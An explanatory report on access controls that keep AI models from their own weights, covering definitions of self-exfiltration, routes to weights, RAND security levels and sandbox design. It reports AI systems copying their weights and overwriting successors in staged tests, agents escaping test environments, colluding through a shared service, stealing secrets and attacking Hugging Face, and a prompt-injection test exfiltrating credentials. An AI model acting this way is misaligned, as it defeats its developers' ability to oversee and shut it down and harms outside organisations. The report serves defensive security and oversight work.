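# Keeping AI models away from their own weights: access controls and how a developer could document that they work

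## What does it mean for a model to have access to its own weights?

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude runs from a large file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, so many developers keep their weights secret and guard them against theft. Since developers began letting models run commands on company computers, they have also had to guard the weights against the model itself. A model with such tools might open the file, copy it to a machine elsewhere, start more copies of itself or change the numbers.

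Access controls are meant to keep a model away from its own weights. They include separate machines for separate jobs, narrow permissions, caps on outgoing data and monitoring of what the model does. Outsiders can rarely see whether these controls work at a given company, and it is hard even to ask without first defining "access" and specifying which weights are meant.

### The file and the machines around it

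Training sets the weights. It begins from arbitrary values and adjusts the numbers a little at a time, over a great many steps, so that the model's outputs fit the training data better. Engineers also call weights parameters, and the size of the file follows from how many there are:

file size = number of parameters × bits per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, or half a terabyte at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy. Redwood Research is a group that studies how to control untrusted AI systems. Its *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* starts from the observation that weights are far bigger than most files that need securing, which might make them easier to protect. But Brown (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, considers an outside attacker who has broken into the data centre and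 can shrink the file before sending it out.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training or release. One training run produces many checkpoints, and staff later add variants for particular products or cheaper hardware, so the weights of a model with a single public name are usually several related files. An inference server loads a checkpoint into its chips' memory and uses it to compute the model's outputs. Each running copy of the model, with its own inputs and outputs, is called an instance. One server can run many instances from a single set of weights in memory, so starting a new instance need not create a new file.

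### What the model receives, and what tools add

In ordinary use, a model's weights affect every output, but the model does not receive them as input. Software first splits the user's text into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, an explainer for software engineers, describes the inference layer as a remote service that runs on fleets of graphics chips, takes in these numbers and returns new ones. The server combines the tokens with the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks one and repeats. If a user asks a chatbot to print its first thousand weights, it may well return a thousand numbers, but they will be made up.

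An agent is a model connected to tools. The model still outputs only tokens, but a program acts on them, so the model can access whatever that program can access. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how this works in the company's coding agent. The model either produces a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the agent software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model stops requesting tools. OpenAI's example is `ls`, the command that lists the files in a folder. Whether a weights file could appear in that list depends on the machine where the command runs and the permissions it runs with.

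In most designs, that program runs separately from the weights. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* divides the work among three servers. The inference server holds the model, the scaffold server keeps track of the agent's loop and passes requests back and forth, and the execution server runs the agent's code. Redwood expects these to be logically separate computers almost everywhere, and probably separate physical machines too, though this is an informed expectation about the industry and not based on inspecting any one company. AI research can be an exception. An agent whose experiments involve a language model can send queries to the inference server, but Redwood also mentions putting model weights directly on the execution server, which some of this work probably requires. In that case, the agent's commands run on the same server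 that stores those weights.

An agent that escapes its sandbox, the restricted environment where its code runs, has therefore not necessarily reached the weights. In summer 2026, after OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, commenters in a forum thread titled *But have the weights left the server* debated whether the weights had also leaked. Several thought a leak unlikely because an agent would have had to get through much of OpenAI's internal systems to find the file. One of them conceded that he was only guessing that the servers were separate. The original poster replied that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy had left, however unlikely a leak was.

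### Four kinds of access

Reading the weights is the most basic kind of access. Two terabytes of numbers do not fit into a model's input, so in practice the agent launches a program that opens the file and returns information about it, such as the values in one layer. Researchers who study the insides of models do this routinely and may have agents do it for them. An outside thief has to break in first. A 2024 report on securing weights by RAND, an American research organisation, describes 38 routes of attack, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. An agent, however, may start with a login that its developer gave it. The usual rule, found in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is to encrypt weights and restrict them to authorised personnel. This rule does not clearly cover an agent, which is not personnel but may well run under an employee's permissions.

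Copying out means transferring the weights to a place that the developer does not control. It has the same end result as a successful theft and produces much of the same network traffic, but it starts inside the company and differs in who runs the weights afterwards. A thief presumably has hardware ready, while a model that has sent its weights to a rented server still needs working inference software there and some way to pay.

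An agent with a valid credential for the inference service can also run another copy of its model without moving or even reading the weights file. One commenter in *But have the weights left the server* described an agent that takes its scaffold software elsewhere and uses stolen credentials to start more instances on the developer's own machines. A search for missing weights would not detect this. An outsider with a stolen credential can also use the model without holding the file, but this case differs because the extra instances continue the agent's own work. Agents also legitimately start other agents to split up a task, so only unauthorised instances count.

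Altering weights includes retraining, overwriting, swapping and deleting them. An outsider who does this is committing sabotage, since thieves mostly want the file intact. RAND recommends regular integrity checks, which compare the file with a record of what it should contain, so that staff notice unauthorised changes. These checks do not detect indirect influence. An agent that writes training data or training code influences the next checkpoint without ever opening the current one. Staff then approve and save the altered weights themselves, so the check passes.

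A competitor can imitate a model without access to its weights by sending it a large number of questions and training a second model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. The second model has new weights but behaves somewhat like the first. Controls on the weights file don't prevent this, so a developer could truthfully state that a model cannot reach its own weights even while a competitor was using its answers to train an imitation.

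### Leike's question and the EU definition

On 13 September 2023, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, published an early statement of the problem, "Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability", in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. At the time, researchers were building tests for many worrying abilities, from weapons advice to persuasion. Leike argued that, for the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions, the most important question was whether the model could steal its own weights and copy them to a server its owner does not control.

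Leike was concerned that a developer could lose control of a model that took its own weights. In his account, a developer controls a model if it can shut the model down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. He proposed that, for the near future, a developer could judge this by whether the model was running on the developer's own servers. If it was, the developer could stop it once something went wrong and limit further harm. Once the weights were elsewhere, the owners of the other machines might not respond, and nobody could hope to find every backup. Leike suggested that a model might take its weights by persuading an employee, tricking an employee, or exploiting flaws in the software that guards them. He added that a model that can take its weights will not necessarily do so, but once it can, the developer has to show that it will not seriously try.

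He thought the best models of 2023 were still bad at tasks of this kind, and the post is mainly a case for measuring the ability before models have it. The argument about irreversibility is convincing. The rule of thumb about servers is less so, because an unauthorised instance on the developer's own hardware passes the test, and the developer cannot shut down an instance it does not know about.

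An official European definition followed in a voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to its home page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). The safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets of a model" from secure storage by "the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor".

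Because that definition covers "access or transfer", an agent that opens the file and does nothing more already meets it. In everyday speech, exfiltration means that something has been taken out, and a company using that sense could deny any exfiltration even after an agent had read the whole file. The brackets around "self-" show that the term covers exfiltration both by the model itself and by a thief. Samwald and colleagues also list self-exfiltration as an example of an insider threat, alongside disgruntled employees.

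The definition is unclear in places. The glossary does not explain "associated assets". Weights in an inference server's memory may or may not count as being in "secure storage". Starting an extra instance with a stolen credential involves no evident access to storage, though the Code separately lists the ability to self-replicate among its sources of risk. Read literally, "unauthorised" applies to the other actor and not to the model, so an agent with permission to inspect its own weights would be exfiltrating them. The workable definition of self-exfiltration is narrower and covers only a model's unauthorised access to, or transfer of, its own weights from secure storage.

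### From a slogan to a claim

The claim "This model cannot reach its weights" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which model, which copies of the weights, which instances, what kinds of access and what period it covers. For example, the claim is true but nearly worthless for a chat service without tools, and it may at the same time be false for a research agent running from the same checkpoint at the same company.

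Samwald and colleagues note that one model may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For most purposes, their term "model" includes the versions with few or no safeguards. A claim about the public release alone would omit the versions that staff test with refusals removed, for which such a claim is most needed.

The word "its" is also a problem, because developers often train several models from one base checkpoint. An agent that cannot access its own weights but copies out a sibling's has released something about as valuable and dangerous. Successors belong in the scope too, because a model might try to overwrite them. *OpenAI o1 system card*, by Willison, quotes OpenAI's safety report on a 2024 test in which o1 came across planted memos about its own replacement. In 2% of those cases, o1 attempted to exfiltrate what the test presented as its weights and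 to overwrite the new model. A claim about o1's own weights would not have covered the attempt to overwrite its successor. Agents that help build the next model may also have a legitimate reason to write to its files, which makes misuse harder to spot.

A developer's claim that a model cannot access its own weights has to cover every copy of them, including backups, files at a cloud provider, weights in server memory and any copies a researcher left on an execution server. It also has to cover every instance of the model, including those in training and testing as well as those that serve staff or customers. The claim needs dates because permissions change whenever someone connects a new tool, and because nobody can check an undated claim against a log.

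The verb needs care too. "Did not reach" is a statement about events, and good logs can support it. "Could not reach" is a statement about the controls, and an uneventful log is weak evidence for it. Developers who want to rely on the controls need the stronger verb. A version with the blanks filled in might run:

> Between 1 January and 30 June, no instance of model M could, without authorisation, read the weights, copy them out of the developer's control, run them as another instance, or alter them. This covers instances in training, testing, internal deployment and customer use, with whatever tools they had. "The weights" means every checkpoint and variant of M, of its siblings and of its successor in training, wherever the developer or a supplier stores them or loads them into memory. "Could" includes acting through another agent, a stolen credential or a deceived employee. "Authorisation"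 means an entry on a list, fixed in advance, of agents, files and permitted operations.

Under the last sentence, a developer who discovers that a model had access it shouldn't have had cannot declare that access authorised after the fact. Research agents can still do their work, provided that someone wrote down beforehand which files they may open.

### When the weights are already public

For an open-weight model, one whose developer has put the weights online for anyone to download, half of this no longer applies. Leike remarked that such models are already exfiltrated when they come out. An agent that runs on one can download its own weights as any member of the public can, and the developer's controls can't prevent that. It still matters whether the agent can find hardware to run them on, start unauthorised instances on the developer's machines, or alter the copy that the developer serves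 to customers. Private variants and the unreleased successor remain fully in scope.

The EU Code draws a similar line. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories must keep up their security measures for a model until its parameters are publicly available for download or securely deleted. The Code also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model, even if its own weights are secret. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download a better model for free, but it makes less sense for self-access. A weak model that can write to its own checkpoint, or to a stronger sibling's, can do damage that no public download would have made possible.

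## How could a running model reach its weights, and has any model done so?

A model can reach its weights only where a copy exists, and a large developer keeps copies in many places. In its 2024 report on securing weights, RAND names five environments that need protection: the training cluster, the research environment where staff fine-tune and study trained models, internal deployment, the public service that customers query, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model.

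### Where the copies are

During training, the weights sit in the memory of many chips. The training software periodically saves a checkpoint to storage so that a crash does not force the run to start over, and these checkpoints accumulate. Researchers copy some of them to other machines for experiments. Once the developer releases the model, each group of inference servers loads its own copy. If the developer rents its computers, a cloud company owns the storage and servers, so access controls also have to account for that company's staff and software. Outside evaluators usually do not need a copy because they can send their tests to the developer's servers, but some of them run the environment the agent acts in.

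RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways to steal weights, and it treats gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls.

OpenAI had to gather a model family's checkpoints in a hurry in July 2026, after agents running on an unreleased model from that family had attacked Hugging Face. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the family were shut down. On 29 July they shut down one more checkpoint, which had low traffic and which they had identified only after that report. They initially missed it even though teams from across the company were working on the incident, so a routine inventory may well miss more.

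### Routes to a copy

The shortest route runs through permissions that the developer has already granted. Suppose that an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a model's test scores fell between two checkpoints. The example is invented, but every step in it is routine work:

1. The agent runs on a research machine under the engineer's account. It opens the settings file of the test, which gives the folder where both checkpoints are.
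2. The engineer's whole team uses that folder, so the account can open everything in it. Say that it holds forty checkpoints, including one of the model that the agent itself runs on.
3. To repeat the test, the agent asks the job scheduler, the software that hands out chips, for a machine. It loads the two checkpoints there and starts an instance of each.
4. The agent saves a corrected version in the same folder, where team members save their own fine-tuned versions.

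The engineer gets a good answer and nothing goes wrong. But throughout the session, the account had three of the four kinds of access to all forty checkpoints, though the task needed only two: it could read them, start instances of them and overwrite them. The fourth kind, copying out, depends on whether the research machine can send large amounts of data outside the company. If authorisation means a list of files fixed in advance, the claim that the model "could not" reach its weights without authorisation is false from the moment the agent logs in, even if it never opens the other 38 files.

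An agent whose permissions do not give it access to the weights may still get closer to them by exploiting a software flaw. The flaw could be in the checkpoint store, the sandbox, the system that checks logins, or a minor service that both the agent and the store use. For this reason, RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when further steps remain.

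An agent can also reach its weights by manipulating people who have access. Leike considered persuasion and trickery in 2023, and RAND's list includes social engineering (deceiving people into giving up access), bribes and extortion. This is easier for an agent that works with the staff than for an outsider, because engineers expect its permission requests and approve many of them out of habit. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* also raises the possibility that a malicious employee could use a well-behaved model to hand its weights to a foreign government. Training the model to stay within its instructions would not help in that case, because it would be following instructions.

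A model could also reach its weights through other agents. An agent with few permissions can pass a request to one with more, or it can find a password that another agent left behind. A developer who examines each agent's permissions separately will not see what the agents can do together.

The last route is leakage through the model's own outputs. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that an ordinary customer could recover some of a model's weights by sending carefully chosen queries and doing algebra on the answers. The attack extracted the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. It relied on details that the service returned about the probabilities of possible next tokens, and OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. The result is mostly of historical interest here because one layer is a small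 fraction of a model, but it did establish that weights can leak through a service that gives nobody access to the file.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND's report is the most detailed public attempt to list such routes. It describes 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords to a military takeover of the building, and draws on published cases and interviews with 32 people. Fourteen of them came from leading AI companies (eight were senior security staff), six from government national security bodies, and six from the information security industry. The others were four independent AI experts who had worked at leading companies and two insider-threat specialists.

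RAND listed a vector if it found that someone had used the vector successfully in a real attack. It also listed vectors that most of the experts who commented on them thought were new but likely, and vectors for which several experts reported cases that are not public. RAND assumes that there are other vectors nobody in the field knows about.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. For each class, experts scored each attack vector from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5, based on the rough likelihood that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The published scores are RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred, not a calculated mean. Experts largely agreed about weak attackers but differed widely about states.

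The five security levels follow from the five classes. RAND placed each protective measure in the lowest level at which the attackers could plausibly carry out the attack that the measure counters, and then revised the result with the experts over several rounds. The levels are cumulative:

- SL1 should stop amateurs and untargeted mass attacks. The developer encrypts weights as best it can and keeps an access log.
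- SL2 should stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. Weights are only on servers, never on laptops, and the developer tracks copies across its network.
- SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. Even authorised users work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval.
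- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store.
- SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions in the world.

RAND wrote this scale for human thieves, and it fits a model less well. The report covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights but not tampering, so an agent that overwrites its successor's checkpoint would not count. The SL2 benchmark also excludes insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could truthfully report that it meets SL2 without disclosing anything about its own agents.

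SL3 is the natural starting point because it covers insiders, but an agent differs from a disgruntled employee. Seven of the 38 vectors involve physical access, and an agent would have to recruit a person to use them. But the security training and fear of prosecution that restrain employees have no obvious counterpart for an agent, and an agent may be better than nearly any employee at finding software flaws.

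The number of attempts changes most. RAND's scores concern a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success is higher when there are many. If each of *n* independent runs has a probability *p* of getting through, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that Anthropic used its Claude model for 141,006 cybersecurity evaluations, which is a realistic value for *n*. Even if the probability of an escape were only one in 100,000 per run, the chance of at least one escape across those runs would be about 76%. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but agents that share what they find can have a higher chance of escaping.

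In July 2026, RAND extended its method beyond weights with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the techniques and design knowledge that make models better, and identifies 44 attack vectors and five levels for them. This knowledge is spread over code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. A research agent has to read a good deal of it to do its work, so a developer could keep every checkpoint from leaving its control and still lose much of the knowledge used to make them.

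### What tests have measured

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests built to find out whether models could use the routes above. The tests cover four parts of self-replication: obtaining money and computers, getting the weights out, installing the model on a new machine, and keeping it running there. AISI tested five models on 20 families of tasks, with easier and harder variants. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in 9 of them on the hardest variants.

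The models could copy weights out when the security around the file was simple. They had trouble passing the identity checks that cloud companies and banks impose and setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests was 5% for models from 2023 and 60% for models from 2025. It still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed.

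These results cover parts of the task in simplified settings. They are good evidence that an agent that has reached an unprotected file can send it elsewhere. A real checkpoint store should be much harder to reach, and RepliBench does not reproduce any company's actual network. The models it tested are also old by now, so its early results are no longer reassuring.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, which its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. The companies gave METR access to the models and to unpublished information about how staff used them. METR examined the models' abilities, their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and how they were monitored. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability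 and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without people knowing.

A rogue deployment does not require the weights file. Agents could run one on the developer's own servers with a working login, so METR's finding mainly concerns unauthorised instances and bears only indirectly on copying the weights out. The words "plausibly" and "minimal" also qualify the finding, since an operation that starts unnoticed may be noticed later. Still, METR had information that outsiders do not normally get, and it could not dismiss the possibility even where doing so would have been most convenient for the companies.

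A model's abilities don't show what it would do if given a chance to copy its weights, so researchers have staged such chances, as in the 2024 test of o1 mentioned earlier. That test used no real weights, and the researchers supplied the memos about a replacement, the motive and an unguarded path. The 2% rate of copying attempts is therefore a poor guide to how often a model would try this in real use.

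Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model in May 2025, described similar behaviour. In a few fictional scenarios, the model made unauthorised copies of its weights on outside servers. It generally did so only when the scenario had it facing retraining for extremely harmful purposes and offered a human-run service that would look after the copy. More often, it continued a copying attempt that the scenario presented as already under way. Such results show that a model can behave this way under pressure from a fictional scenario, but not whether it would do so without one. A model may also recognise that a scenario is staged.

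A 2026 case involved a much more capable model and no planted weights. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that an Anthropic researcher urged an early version of the company's Mythos model to escape from a secured sandbox and then send the researcher a message. The model did both, then went beyond the task by building a chain of exploits that gave it broad internet access. Because the researcher had asked for the escape, it is evidence of the model's ability but only weak evidence of its inclination. The extra steps are harder to explain by the request. They did not involve weights, but a control that relies on agents stopping when the task is done would have failed.

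### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

By the summer of 2026, real incidents had occurred that resembled the staged tests. The best documented took place at OpenAI during an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work and relied on isolation instead.

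OpenAI says it thought that each run took place in its own container, a closed-off software environment, and that the agents had no direct connection to the internet. When the agents needed to install software packages, an internal OpenAI service could fetch the packages from outside for them. Many of the containers used the same login for this service.

The agents used this service both to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in it, which required only the login that OpenAI had given them. Reaching the internet required flaws in the service's software, and agents found several, including some that its maker had not known about. Accounts of the incident differ in emphasis. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, attribute it to a previously unknown vulnerability,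 while YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), which reports on a lawsuit by the state, describes a shared service that OpenAI had misconfigured. OpenAI's own chronology supports both accounts, since agents cooperated through the shared login and then needed the software flaws to reach the internet.

OpenAI had warnings. An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity brought the package service down. Staff then discovered that someone had administrator control over the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

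From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents took part in the message board and about 700 in the attack, according to California's complaint, as reported by YAC News. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) cites Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had hijacked user accounts there and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI attributes that activity to an unrelated research workload and has found no evidence of a connection with the July attack.

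The agents were looking for answers to the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task over part of the model's training, where doing so sometimes earned a reward. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that customers get. This gives a developer some reassurance about its public product, but instances in training and testing run without that software and those instructions.

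The events most relevant to weights happened on 19 July, when agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. In one evaluation run, agents exploited a publicly known operating system flaw to take control of the machine running their container, then moved on to connected machines. In another run, agents from a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to make themselves administrators again, then gained administrator control of a cluster of machines that a cloud company managed for OpenAI.

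That day agents also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the system where OpenAI stored them. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. According to OpenAI's timeline, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, the agents read the secrets at 14:43, and the first steps to stop the runs came at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

Gallagher and colleagues report that Anthropic's incidents happened because an error gave the model internet access in a handful of cyber evaluations that were meant to be offline. The model mistook outside organisations for part of the test and attacked them. It took infrastructure credentials and a database of production data from one, and used malicious software to steal credentials from another. The first breaches happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted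 it to review its records.

Meta disclosed a breach of the same type in August. Pardesi and Dey report that the fault lay with Irregular, an outside company that runs cyber evaluations for Meta and had accidentally given the model internet access. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and denied that any agent had escaped from a sandbox. That description is fair, since a model that finds an open connection has not broken out of anything. But because an evaluator's mistake can give a model internet access, an inventory of routes to the weights has to include evaluators who hold no weights.

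After identifying its agents as the attackers, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference on the main model involved and on models derived from it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also encrypted the model and cut off researchers' access. After that, each kind of work using the affected models needed approval. OpenAI had already withdrawn another internal model that year. According to Transformer, that model had ignored an instruction to keep benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI improved its safeguards and put the model back into internal use. It disclosed the episode at least ten weeks after it happened.

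The number of such cases is disputed. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to YAC News, the central allegation is that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents but told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The suit's figures and Mills's clearly measure different things, and none of them measures how many agents touched weights.

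### Did any of them reach the weights?

None of these accounts reports that an agent read, copied out or altered a model's weights. Transformer mentions a model copying itself to an outside server, but only as something that might happen after an escape. The coverage of Anthropic's and Meta's incidents describes damage to other organisations, in environments built for testing, and does not mention weights.

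OpenAI's case is less clear. Its detailed list of what the agents took includes no weights. OpenAI also states that the activity did not affect customer data or how its products worked, but it makes no equivalent statement about weights and does not expressly rule out that agents reached them. It names some of the 956 secrets but does not say whether any of the others opened a checkpoint store. It also does not describe how the machines that the agents controlled connect to the machines that hold checkpoints.

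Several facts suggest that the agents did not reach the weights. They were looking for test answers, which the weights would not have given them. The machines they had taken over run agents' code and, in the usual design, are separate from the inference servers. A transfer of terabytes would also have been much larger than anything else in OpenAI's chronology, whose largest reported single download is a 731-megabyte file.

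Two other facts leave room for doubt. Reading a file, or starting another instance from it, produces no large transfer. OpenAI also began replacing the encryption keys that protect the affected checkpoints. This is a sensible precaution after agents have read a store of secrets, and it does not imply that OpenAI found any sign of access. But OpenAI would have had less reason to do it if it were confident that no relevant key had been exposed.

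Outside scrutiny covers little of the relevant period. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents took over OpenAI's own cluster and read its secrets on 19 July, six days after the review period ended. OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but OpenAI's own report remains the main public account of that day.

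## How do isolation and permissions keep a model away from its weights?

How close OpenAI's agents came to the weights on 19 July 2026 depended on which other systems they could reach from the machines they had taken over, and which logins worked on those systems. A developer decides both when it designs its network and assigns permissions, usually long before any agent does something wrong.

### Stores, servers and sandboxes

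Most designs separate the inference servers from the machines that run agents' code, as Redwood describes. The usual advice is to keep the stored weights separate from both.

The weight store comes first because the other controls depend on knowing where the weights are. RAND recommends that developers isolate weight storage from outside connections and keep a central inventory of models. Only the service that loads checkpoints onto inference servers and the service that runs training jobs regularly need to connect to the store. Most staff don't need a connection, and neither do agents that write ordinary software.

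An inference server is harder to close off because it has to hold the weights in usable form while it answers requests. Limiting what callers can request helps protect it. If the server accepts only tokens and returns only tokens, the caller has no command for opening a file. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends that applications contact the model only through a narrow interface of this kind. But engineers also need a maintenance login to update the server's software and fix faults. If that login is on a network that agents can reach, the narrow interface protects very little.

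The sandbox where the agent's code runs has no network route to the store or the inference servers. Requests to the model go through the scaffold server.

Software then has to check requests that cross between zones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) restates an old security rule, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every request from an untrusted component against a policy. Many systems check a user once at login and then trust the session, which works badly for an agent that may take thousands of actions in one session.

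In a well-built system, the agent that had to explain a drop in test scores would meet four obstacles on its way to the checkpoint folder:

1. The sandbox has no route to the store, so the connection fails.
2. If someone has opened a route by mistake, the store requires a credential, and the sandbox contains none.
3. If the agent has found a credential elsewhere, the store checks whether that identity may read that file at that time.
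4. If the agent gets the file anyway, the contents are encrypted, and the key service gives keys only to approved software.

Four obstacles are much better than one if they fail independently, but they often don't. A model with access to an administrator account that can change network routes, issue credentials and approve software could remove all four at once. This is why the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI are worrying, regardless of what each one gave access to.

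### What each boundary depends on

A security boundary's "trusted computing base" is everything that has to work correctly for the boundary to hold. A smaller trusted computing base is easier to check. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three kinds of sandbox with very different trusted computing bases.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own computer inside a process sandbox. The operating system lets the agent's commands read files and write to one working folder, and it denies them network access by default. This approach is fast and uses few resources, but the commands share a kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer, so a single kernel flaw may be enough for a command to escape the sandbox. The sandbox also depends on a privileged process outside it, which decides whether to sandbox each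 command. A manipulated prompt or a tired user's click can therefore lead to a command running unsandboxed.

The claude.ai chat service runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. A layer called gVisor handles most of the code's requests to the operating system, so few reach the real kernel. Each container and its files last for only one session.

Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel, files and list of running programs. To reach the real computer, an agent that takes over the simulated one has to get past the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, or exploit something the two computers share, such as a folder. Anthropic gives the example that if the software checks a file's path before it follows shortcuts, a shortcut inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. Of the six isolation mechanisms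 in Cowork's virtual machine, only two would still work if an agent gained full control inside it.

A separate network removes the path altogether. Shah and colleagues note that traditional sandboxes rely on a large amount of trusted code, which invariably contains flaws, and expect that AI systems may eventually escape from them. They suggest air-gapping, with no network connection except one narrow interface for using the model. The code for that interface could be small enough to prove mathematically that it matches its specification. The isolation then depends on the interface and on nobody adding another connection. OpenAI's test containers also had no direct internet connection, but they shared a package service that was a wide and poorly understood gateway.

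Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose going further and building the separation into the processor. The model's code would run on cores with no physical connection to the supervising software's memory, and every input and output would pass through a channel that the supervisor controls. Someone would first have to build these chips, and the developer would still have to trust the chips, the supervising software and a detector of bad behaviour, and the design does not specify how that detector works. The design also confines the model together with its weights, so it would do more to stop the model from copying them out than from reading them.

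Anthropic's experience suggests that the type of sandbox matters less than the parts a company adds to it. The hypervisors and other widely used components held up, but a proxy that Anthropic wrote to check outgoing connections against a list of permitted addresses failed. An outside researcher showed that instructions in a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The proxy allowed the upload because that service's address was on the list, since Cowork needs the service to work. Anthropic now treats each entry on such a list as permission to do everything the address allows.

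The same mistake is easy to make with weights. An engineer might add the address of the company's file storage to the list because agents need test data from it. If the checkpoints are in another folder of the same storage system, the sandbox now has a route to them, and only that system's permissions prevent the agents from reading them.

This account has limits as evidence. Claude Code and Cowork run on customers' computers, so their sandboxes mainly protect customers. Only the claude.ai container protects Anthropic's infrastructure, and Anthropic does not describe how any of the three relates to a checkpoint store. Still, the account is unusually detailed. Willison (2026) praised it because sandbox makers rarely document their work thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a sandbox.

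### Permissions for agents

Isolation limits which machines an agent can contact, and permissions limit what it can do on them. An agent that runs under an employee's account gets all of that employee's permissions, like the agent that needed to compare two checkpoints but could open forty. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for credentials automatically available wherever the agent runs, whether or not its task requires them.

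In February 2026, Anthropic ran a test in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The set-up steps included a request to read the employee's file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from its user, a safety filter had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, by blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials file out of reach. If the file had contained a login for a checkpoint store, better training of the model would have done little to protect the weights.

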